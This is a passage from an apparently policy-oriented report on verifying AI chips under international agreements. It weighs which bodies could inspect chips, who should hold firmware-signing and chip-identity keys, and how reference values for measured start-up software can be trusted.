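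Academics have produced some of the most useful evidence about these systems, including the discovery of flaws in AMD's protected memory and both studies of chip images. They also work more openly than any other candidate. The Bochum team released its images, design data and algorithms, which let other researchers check its conclusions later. But academics can't demand access to closed firmware or choose chips from a company's data centre, and they study what interests them, so nobody can count on them to review each new chip.

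A national laboratory could have the microscopes, vetted staff and government backing. The Huawei centre comes closest to this model, and its record shows a conflict of interest. When the centre found a flaw, it normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases it could delay giving Huawei the details so that Britain could protect itself first, and it did so in 2019. Britain was defending its own networks, whereas a state inspecting a rival's chips would be tempted to keep a flaw secret and exploit it.

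Two rival laboratories could reduce this problem by examining the same design, each with its own random sample of chips. Neither would have to trust the other, and if one hid a flaw, the other might still report it. The vendor would have to open its files to both, and its government would have to allow it. Baker and colleagues note that much of the design information for leading AI chips has reportedly already been stolen, so disclosure may harm the vendor less than it seems, though its lawyers might still object.

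Ansari describes proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage. A treaty could give such an agency the right to enter data centres and choose which chips to inspect, a right that none of the other candidates has. Staffing it would be hard, because its inspectors would need the trust of several rival governments. The Huawei centre needed only about 40 people, and even there few qualified because the work required both skill and security clearance.

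### Who would hold the keys and reference values

The holder of a firmware signing key can change a chip's firmware after an audit, so a verifier who distrusts the vendor would not want the vendor to hold the only key. But if the verifier held it instead, the verifier could sign firmware that spied on the declaring party or shut down its chips. It would be safer to extend Caliptra's support for joint signatures so that all three parties must sign. The vendor would sign to confirm that the firmware works, the verifier to confirm that its auditor has examined the firmware, and the declaring party to confirm that it has no objection. Collecting three signatures would delay updates, which could be serious when an update fixes a dangerous flaw. Nvidia would also have to agree to the change for its GPUs.

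The key that certifies each chip's identity is more dangerous to share, because anyone who holds it can certify chips that do not exist. A treaty body might split the key among its members so that none could use it alone. For chips already sold, the vendor has issued the certificates, and nobody can be sure what else it has signed. The verifier can limit the damage with the register of chips that also helps against stolen keys.

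If a build is reproducible, outsiders don't have to trust whoever publishes its reference values. In the toy example, anyone who has the approved software 12, 34 and 56 can calculate the value 43. When outsiders can't reproduce the build, they have to accept the value from somebody else, and the Huawei centre's experience suggests that this will usually be the case at first.

Baker and colleagues propose a way around this for software that one side wants to keep secret. The verifier and the declaring party would together simulate an approved start-up inside protected memory and record the measurements it produces, so neither would depend on the designer's reference values. But the protected memory needs a trustworthy processor of its own. If the simulation ran on an ordinary Intel or AMD server, the new reference values would depend on that company's keys and firmware, which a rival state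 may have no more reason to trust than Nvidia's.
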